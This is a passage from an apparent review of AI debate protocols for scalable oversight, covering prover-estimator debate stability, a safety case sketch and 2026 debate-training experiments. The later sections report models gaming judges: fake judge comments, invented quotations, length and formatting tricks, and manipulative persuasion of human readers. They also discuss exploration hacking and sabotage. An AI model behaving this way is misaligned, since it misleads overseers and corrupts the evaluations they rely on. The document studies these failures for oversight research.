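Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every question at the bottom is different, Bob and the judge must consult human judgement at least 0.98 × ρ^d times between them to be right at least 99% of the time. This count includes Bob's predictions of what people would say, and in the five-level example it comes to 1,004. With too few consultations, they will probably never look at some set of answers that would reverse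 the conclusion. Doing better would require knowing something about how human judgement works or, as Li and colleagues speculate, using the fact that Alice's computation is limited too.

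## True answers that prover-estimator debate rejects

Prover-estimator debate protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. If the conclusion depends too heavily on each part, Bob can deny her the reward by making small errors in his probabilities, even though her answer is correct and she knows why.

### How much error an argument can absorb

In each round, Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers to Alice's q sub-claims, and the protocol draws one combination at random. Bob's marginal probability for a sub-claim is the total probability of all the combinations in which it is true. In the corrected version of the protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability in terms of these marginal probabilities. A correct argument is ρ-stable if, however Bob assigns his probabilities,

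chance that the draw gives the wrong conclusion ≤ ρ × Bob's largest error in any marginal probability

Suppose eight of twelve studies support a drug, the majority decides, and Bob's largest error is 1 percentage point. On average, at most 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 of the eight supporting studies come out wrong in a draw. There is no longer a majority only if at least two of them are wrong in the same draw, which can happen in at most 0.08/2 = 4% of draws. Bob can reach this limit by making a random pair wrong in 4% of draws and none wrong in the rest, so ρ is 4.

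Here ρ depends on the share of studies that support the drug, not the number of studies. If 800 of 1,200 studies support it, ρ is still 4. If all twelve do, ρ falls to 2. In an example from Li and colleagues, 50 of 99 papers support a claim, so a single wrong answer reverses the conclusion and ρ is 50. Alice could be right about all 99 papers and her argument would still be too fragile to use.

Now suppose the conclusion holds only if all q steps hold, so one wrong step reverses it. If Bob is off by 1 percentage point on each step, a draw contains q × 0.01 wrong steps on average. Bob makes the conclusion wrong most often by never putting two wrong steps in the same draw. The conclusion is then wrong in q × 1% of draws, so ρ = q. For twelve steps, that is 12% of draws.

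Training needs about ρ^d debates to get a usable signal over d levels of splitting, compared with q^d for random checking. With twelve sub-claims and three levels, the majority vote needs about 4³ = 64 debates instead of 12³ = 1,728. For the chain, ρ is also 12, so both methods need 1,728.

Purely conjunctive arguments, in which every step has to hold, therefore gain nothing, and regrouping the steps doesn't help. If Alice splits the same chain in two at each level, ρ falls to 2, but she needs eleven levels to reach all 1,728 steps, and 2¹¹ is 2,048, which is still more than 1,728.

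This affects questions that developers care about, such as whether any of a program's 1,728 functions leaks passwords. If one does and Alice knows which, ρ is only 1 at every level, because Bob can reverse the conclusion only by being wrong about that function. If none does, Alice has to defend every function, and training takes as much work as random checking. Showing that a program is broken therefore takes much less work under this protocol than showing that it is safe.

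Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural because they distrust any argument that is highly sensitive to individual pieces of evidence when each piece relies on fuzzy human judgement. Scientists who combine many studies check for such sensitivity by leaving out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

That defence works for drug trials but not for mathematical proofs, whose steps can all be certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a machine check proofs of mathematical sub-claims, for example in Lean. A proof checker accepts or rejects the whole chain, so a million steps become one sub-claim, and Bob can't add a small doubt to each. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in the debate. The suggestion also doesn't help with long legal or medical arguments, because nobody can state most of their steps formally.

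### The error in the first version

The first version, published in June 2025, required errors to shrink as they moved up the argument. If Bob was off by less than ε on the sub-claims, the conclusion had to shift by less than ε/2. Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen found a mistake in this version and became co-authors of the correction in July 2026.

The 2025 protocol drew the answers one at a time, and Bob could condition his probability for each sub-claim on the answers already drawn. When Alice chose a sub-claim for the next round, she could attack this conditional probability. But the earlier answers were drawn at random and could be false, so the conditional probability was not Bob's real estimate.

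An obfuscating Alice could exploit the difference. Take again the false claim with four sub-claims, one of them false, where neither debater knows which. Bob describes this honestly, so every draw contains exactly one false answer. Alice then always picks the fourth sub-claim:

- In three draws out of four, the false answer is among the first three, so Bob's conditional probability for the fourth sub-claim is 100%. The sub-claim is really false one time in four, so Alice gains 1/4 on average by betting that he has overrated it.
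- In the remaining draws, the first three answers are all true, so his conditional probability for the fourth is 0. The sub-claim is really true three times in four, so she gains 3/4 on average by betting that he has underrated it.

Her overall average is 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8. With one level of splitting, the 2025 version guaranteed an honest Alice less than 1/64.

If Bob gave each sub-claim a 3/4 chance regardless of the earlier answers, he would avoid these losses, but all four would then come out true in 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of draws. To stay consistent, he would have to give a 32% chance to a claim he knows is false, and a lying Alice would collect the opening reward that often.

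In the corrected protocol, Alice can attack only the marginal probability. It stays at 3/4 regardless of the draw, so her expected gain in the last round is zero.

This correction makes honest arguments harder to defend. Bob has to be free to say that sub-claims depend on each other, because otherwise he can't resist obfuscation. A dishonest Bob can use the same freedom to concentrate his errors in a few draws, where they do the most damage. The 2025 definition ruled this out by limiting his error after every possible sequence of earlier answers, so one wrong answer could not make another much more likely. The table shows how often the conclusion is wrong if Bob is off by 1 point on each sub-claim that matters:

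| Argument | Independent errors | Coordinated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, with 8 of 12 studies in favour | 0.27% | 4% |
| Chain of 12 necessary steps | 11.4% | 12% |

A majority vote could shrink errors under the 2025 definition, but no argument can under the corrected one, because Bob can always put all the errors he needs into the same 1% of draws. The new theorem therefore allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ ≥ 1 at each level.

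### Whether independent evidence makes an argument stable

The 2025 version also included a general recipe for stability. Wherever an argument relied on a human judgement, Alice would supply many independent pieces of evidence and a majority vote would settle the point, with further votes at each higher level. The recipe adapted a method that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

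Suppose each step in a chain of twelve has nine pieces of evidence, all correct, and Bob's estimate for each piece is off by 1 percentage point. A step fails only if at least five of its nine pieces come out wrong. If the errors are independent, the chain fails in only about one draw in seven million. But Bob can coordinate his errors so that whenever any pieces come out wrong, exactly five do, all in the same step. The chain then fails in 12 × 9/5 = 21.6% of draws, compared with 12% if Alice had offered no extra evidence.

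The claim that independent evidence yields stable arguments therefore fails after the correction, and the July 2026 version no longer contains the theorem. More evidence can't bring ρ below 12 for this chain.

Adding independent studies still makes the majority more likely to be right. If each study has a two-thirds chance of supporting the true answer, twelve independent studies fail to produce a majority for it about 18% of the time, and 120 fail about 0.01% of the time. The majority in a large collection will also usually be close to two-thirds, which keeps ρ near 4.

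But someone has to know that the studies are independent, and the 2025 version says the protocol can't check this. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a short forum note, works out the effect of a shared weakness in the evidence. For example, if every study used the same faulty blood test, a thousand studies would be no more reliable than one. Even if the errors in any two pieces of evidence have a correlation of only 0.01, an unlimited number of pieces is worth no more than 100 independent ones.

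Checking the pieces one by one does not reveal the problem, because each is as accurate as an independent piece would be. The note suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates, but a dishonest debater could build a clean record first.

The corrected definition of stability doesn't need independence, since it assumes that Bob coordinates his errors as harmfully as possible. Developers still need some reason to believe that most of the evidence supports the true answer, because a stable argument can be wrong if all its evidence comes from one bad source.

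### Barnes's objection

Elizabeth Barnes raised a broader objection in 2025, in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading, but the corrected version kept it.

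Jacob Pfau of UK AISI asked her to explain. Her main point was that the protocol does not solve the examples that Barnes and Christiano gave in 2020. The honest arguments about icebergs and trains were long and depended on many essential steps, much like the dishonest ones. She had always seen this as a completeness problem. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then large arguments lose whether they are good or bad, and the original task was to tell the two apart.

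Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. But he and Brown-Cohen stress in the post that the protocol doesn't need stability to be safe. Pfau thought the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, even if Barnes had already expected such arguments to threaten only completeness.

Soundness matters because a protocol without it trains models to lie. But Barnes is right that soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a judge can achieve it by rejecting every large argument. Prover-estimator debate goes further by accepting some large arguments that nobody has written out in full, such as nested majority votes with wide margins, though it helps much less with long chains of reasoning.

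Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked which claims might lack a stable argument. Barnes answered that an argument does not count as stable if errors can accumulate in it, as in a proof that needs every step to be correct. This was true of the 2025 definition. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but they take as much work as random checking, so her answer still holds in practice.

She added that an argument has to be compact, and that stability and compactness trade off against each other. The important measure is how quickly a debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest. Irving explained that Alice must also know the answers to her sub-claims, because otherwise she could rewrite a question in algebraic form and get any amount of independent evidence, all of it useless because she couldn't interpret it.

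One of Barnes's two broad grounds for hope was that obfuscation may be rare in practice. Her method for building obfuscated arguments might not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. Or the debaters might usually have a compact, stable argument for whatever they know. She thought counterexamples to this were easy to find, such as translating a language without any paired texts, but they might be uncommon. The people in her own experiments might also have used poor tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

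The other hope is a protocol that detects when the debaters would have found a flaw if there were one. Debaters who understand the mathematics behind a primality test can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, but they can't tell which range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048. If a protocol could detect this difference, the judge could trust some arguments that are large and unstable. The protocol still wouldn't cover knowledge for which the model has no argument that people can understand.

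To measure how often stable arguments exist, Pfau proposed questions such as whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like in such a debate. If honest debaters regularly lost, that would count against the first hope, at least for questions of research taste.

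### What a safety case would still need

Irving and Pfau had already considered what developers would need besides a sound protocol. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for considering a system safe enough for a particular use. This one makes four main claims:

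1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. At that point, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the agent is in use, because the developers keep training it with debates about its answers and actions.
4. An agent that makes so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Prover-estimator debate is meant to support the second claim. Buhl and colleagues compare it with an imaginary full debate that follows every branch and has simulated human judges decide each one. Real training can only approximate its results, so they also need the relevant questions to be stable, meaning that a small deviation would not turn a true answer into a false one. They were not sure how to show this and left the space for evidence blank.

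One of their suggestions was to turn an unstable computation into a stable one with the same results. The 2025 voting recipe was an attempt to do this, but the correction removed it. The case also needs a proof that the protocol approximates the full debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published one a month later, but did not publish a correct version for another thirteen months.

The published rules require Alice to answer yes or no before the debate starts, although Buhl and colleagues say that "the protocol will simply return no answer" when a question is unstable. Developers can see from her average reward that many of her arguments are failing, but not which answers to withhold. Identifying those answers would be easier with the later protocol by Li and colleagues, in which Bob can object that a particular argument is too sensitive. Developers could then discard that answer, though they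 would lose it even if it was true.

The safety case also needs protection against exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument it wants to keep hidden. Training would then appear to have finished even though better strategies existed. One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence against exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap.

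The human judgements must be good too. Random mistakes should average out during training, but systematic ones won't. Prover-estimator debate also lets Alice define the same term differently in different sub-claims, a problem that cross-examination was designed to prevent. Buhl and colleagues hope a future protocol can combine the two methods.

Finally, the setting must be one where a few errors do little damage. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as possible, so successful sabotage must require more bad actions than the agent can take in one session. For example, if the agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 1% of them wrong, sabotage must need well over ten bad actions. The agent also must not be able to coordinate with later copies of itself after a reset. As an extra precaution, the developers would run several debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passed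 all of them.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. They also worry that research taste and research plans may be hard to defend step by step, because researchers often learn what works from many past examples. An agent could be right that an experiment is worth running but have no argument that wins the debate.

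## What models do when they are trained to win debates

The theorems about debate apply to debaters who already play well. Only experiments can show whether training produces such debaters. In 2026, several teams began training recent language models to win debates. Earlier experiments mostly tested whether reading a debate helps a judge, and the gains were clearest when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see.

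Most of the new experiments use a simple game in which Alice writes a solution to a problem, Bob criticises it, and a weaker model judges whether Alice is right. Alice gets more reward if the judge accepts her solution, and Bob gets more if it doesn't. One model usually plays both roles. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer, so the main measure of success is how often that answer is correct.

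The obvious alternative to debate is to train Alice against the judge with no opponent. This tends to cause reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of getting better at the task. Researchers call it judge hacking when the flaws are the judge's, and Bob can do it too.

### Better solutions, worse criticism

In July 2026, Wells and colleagues reported early results on competition mathematics. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. With this judge, Alice's accuracy on new problems rose more than it did without an opponent, but less than when the team rewarded her for matching the true answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares these results with its own.

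Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts got worse. In one version, Alice replied to Bob's criticism and Bob then had the last word. After the first 50 training steps, the judge was right much less often, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. Bob had learned to condemn every solution harshly, for instance by calling it incomplete or not up to the standard of a proof. He had also learned to say at first that a solution looked correct and then attack it in his final turn, when Alice could no longer answer.

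Alice kept improving because her training compared her attempts with each other. The team had her attempt each problem eight times and reinforced the attempts that scored above average. As a made-up example, suppose Bob's attacks lead the judge to accept only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most of Alice's correct solutions would lose, but they would still win four times as often as her wrong ones, so training would favour them.

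The published curves come from a single run of each method, and the team had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without an opponent. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, all the methods did about equally well. That judge could already mark nearly every solution correctly before training began, so Bob had little to add.

### What an opponent adds

The experiment that Kenton and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice and Bob, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, as a new model might overtake the older one that supervises it. The table gives her best accuracy on problems held back from training:

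| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no opponent | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, which is only 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. Alice's accuracy stayed level when she had an opponent, but fell when she didn't, even as her reward kept rising. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

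Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments into her solutions that were written as if they came from the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob criticised her solutions, Alice didn't learn to insert fake comments, though she still skipped steps.

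*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* raises doubts about why an opponent helps. It extends the pixel test from the 2018 debate paper. The judge sees only 4 of an image's 36 squares, and the agents that choose them are programs that calculate the best moves against the judge, not language models. When the judge had learned only from random squares, a lone agent named the image correctly less often the harder it optimised, with declines of 3.1% to 22.8% across six sets of images. Debate prevented the decline but was never more than 2.9% better than a lone agent with no skill at choosing squares. When the judge learned from the squares the agents chose, debate was about as effective as a lone agent.

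In that test, the opponent mostly kept the judge from being fooled. According to the complexity theorems, debate also lets a judge settle questions that the judge couldn't settle without it. The DeepMind results don't show which of these two effects was responsible.

### Critics that hack the judge

The DeepMind result depended on limiting how much Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The judge favoured long critiques whatever they contained. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced Bob's reward when he exceeded them, though he could still reason privately at any length. They think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

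Bob still used tricks within the limit, such as writing in bold and capitals and quibbling about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Bob ended up behaving the same way whether he was told to confirm correct solutions or to attack them.

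In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as he can whether or not his client is guilty. They think it is acceptable for Bob to lie because developers discard everything except Alice's first answer. But they admit that his behaviour doesn't inspire confidence, and that a word limit may also stop him from explaining a subtle flaw.

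The length limit may partly explain why the judge held up better at DeepMind than in the July experiment, where a critique could run to 768 tokens, or well over 500 words. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the problems. The Qwen model in the July experiment could already solve most of the problems it was given, and they think this led that team to weaken it by restricting its reasoning.

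People are vulnerable to such tactics too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models argue about who was guilty in four detective stories. In most versions, one side used anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length to sway the reader. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

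Extra length had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but no single tactic had a statistically significant effect. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical attempts might have less effect. They also told the models which tactics to use, whereas a model trained against human judges might find better ones. Only 30% of readers correctly identified the manipulative side. Those readers chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other readers.

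Readers were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% versus 41%). But there were only four stories, and each had the same speaking order in every version, so the difference may come from the stories themselves.

### Proposed repairs

One fix is to let Alice reply to Bob. With the weakened judge, this brought her accuracy almost back to the level that debate achieved with the standard judge. Alice's replies used capitals and accusations just as Bob's attacks did, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. Letting her reply did not help with the standard judge.

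Wells and colleagues suggested penalising Bob heavily when Alice can show that his criticism is unfounded, or having both sides write their closing statements at the same time so that neither gets the last word. They didn't know whether such changes would make the protocol robust or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

Another option is to require Bob to defend a rival answer, so that he can't criticize Alice's without taking a position himself. The image experiment showed that if Bob has to commit early and Alice's answer is strong, his best move is to give the same answer. The score is then zero whatever the judge sees, so neither side has a reason to reveal useful evidence. The proposed solution is for Bob to name his answer only after all the evidence has been revealed.

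The results for this rule are mixed. In two-turn debates about handwritten digits, a judge who saw only the evidence named the right digit 88% of the time when Bob committed late and 58% when he committed early. But Alice's own answers, which are the ones developers would use, were right 88% of the time when Bob committed late and 94% when he committed early.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving human judges checklists that cover the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections. Readers who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This difference may arise because careful readers are more likely to mention such evidence, and nobody has tested whether telling judges to focus on it would help.

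### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by selecting from debates written in advance. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the debates. Choosing the solutions with the best scores imitates training Alice, and choosing the most damaging critiques imitates training Bob.

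The main test used 28 questions. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy, but adding an ordinary critique to each solution prevented this. Choosing the most damaging critiques brought no further measurable gain. Replies from Alice helped with programming and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs, where giving Alice more time to think worked better than debate.

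Sonnet had to write its critiques without reasoning privately first. It often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, so by then the judge had reason to distrust it.

The result seems to conflict with DeepMind's early runs, in which debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without an opponent, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. Both findings could be right, because selection only picks from what a model already writes, whereas training can build up tactics the model would rarely have tried. An ordinary critic may be good enough until Alice learns to get around it, and Arcadia Alignment suggests that training Bob may only start to help then.

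In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic improves a weak judge's verdicts, again without training any models. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, on programming and logic puzzles. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. It helped only when two conditions were both met: the critic was better than the judge at distinguishing right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

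*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later version of their results, adds mathematics and reports that the judge's accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in five of eight pairings. Further exchanges after the first critique made little difference.

The judges often just followed the critic, which Elasky and colleagues call rubber stamping. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Rubber stamping works while critics are honest, but a dishonest critic would exploit it.

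The critics in Elasky and colleagues' setup had no reason to be dishonest, because they could agree with the solution if they thought it was right. One commenter objected that this was a more elaborate grader, not the adversarial debate that scalable oversight needs to test. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and said they wanted to train models on both kinds of game.

### The failed test of prover-estimator debate

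Guan and Hou are the only ones in this group to try a protocol designed to resist obfuscation. Their questions were about passages several thousand words long. Alice had to show that a particular answer was correct, Bob was the estimator, and a stronger model replaced the human judge.

Most of the work used models with 1 billion parameters. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and Alice barely changed during training. In a sample debate with a 3-billion-parameter model, the parts had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave each one a probability near 50% even though he could read the passage. An 8-billion-parameter model did no better in 120 rounds of training, which took four days.

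Guan and Hou write that the agents either exploited Bob's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Their measurements fit uninformative play much better, since Alice hardly changed and so hadn't learned to exploit Bob. They also call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale, but the experiment can't separate the two because the models were too small to split up a claim sensibly.

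The training also departed from the theory's zero-sum game, because Bob learned from the stronger model's verdict on every sub-claim. Developers would not have such verdicts for claims too hard to judge. The experiment therefore shows that small models struggle to give accurate probabilities even with direct help, but it doesn't test whether the zero-sum game would teach a capable Bob to give them.

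### Could these experiments have revealed obfuscated arguments?

An experiment can reveal an obfuscated argument only if Alice defends a false answer in many steps, Bob knows the answer is false but can't find the flaw, and the judge can't settle the question alone. None of these experiments set up that situation.

In the mathematics experiments, Bob could read Alice's whole solution before he replied, much as in doubly-efficient debate, where she has to write everything out. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so Bob didn't need to find the flawed step if he could work out the answer himself. Arcadia Alignment used programs and formal proofs, which a computer can check. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they kept their debates shallow, planted no hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation.

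Alice also had little incentive to obfuscate. In one test, DeepMind instructed her to give wrong answers, but training still brought her accuracy back to about its usual peak. Kenton and colleagues suspect that she could win more easily by ignoring the instruction and solving the problem. She would have more incentive to obfuscate on problems she can't solve, or where the true answer is hard to defend.

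A side experiment at DeepMind came the closest of any of them. When the team trained Bob on the true answers, it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. A debater that can identify a wrong solution but can't persuade the judge is in the same position as the honest side in an obfuscated argument. Kenton and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation: the judge was hard to persuade, or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. To find out which explanation is right, they would have to check whether Bob could point to the actual mistake.

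In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) offer data for such checks. They note that most oversight experiments record whether the judge reached the right verdict, but not whether anyone found the real error. Their collection includes flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the invented language Lojban, and experts have marked or described errors in many of them. Some examples are arguments that correctly call a program faulty but give the wrong reason, which researchers could use to study critics who bluff. But experts could find these errors, unlike the flaws in an obfuscated argument.

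In 2025, in the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving complained that the experiments since the original debate paper had been too underpowered, in various ways, to detect obfuscated arguments. He thought that too little empirical work had gone into the details as a result. He hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets built to probe the problem.

Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a high standard of success, such as getting the right answer with very high reliability. Researchers who only try to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. In the detective study, for example, hundreds of readers each spent about 15 minutes on the whole task. The study could detect an average shift in verdicts, but it could not show whether a skilled liar can reliably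 defeat an expert judge.

Pfau expected language models to apply much of what they learn on checkable tasks to vaguer ones, so his main concern was how many resources it would take to make this more reliable with debate. He proposed questions about whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next. These questions would not test obfuscation directly, because the honest debater can see the proof and knows what is wrong with the opponent's argument.

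No published experiment appears to have trained debaters on arguments with a flaw neither side can find. Researchers could build one from the factoring example by multiplying two large primes themselves, so that only they would know which range contains a factor. They could test whether Alice learns to hide the false claim among many true ones, and whether a given protocol stops rewarding her for it. It would be harder to find out whether models discover such arguments on ordinary questions, like the ones about icebergs, because the researchers might not be able to find the flaw either.
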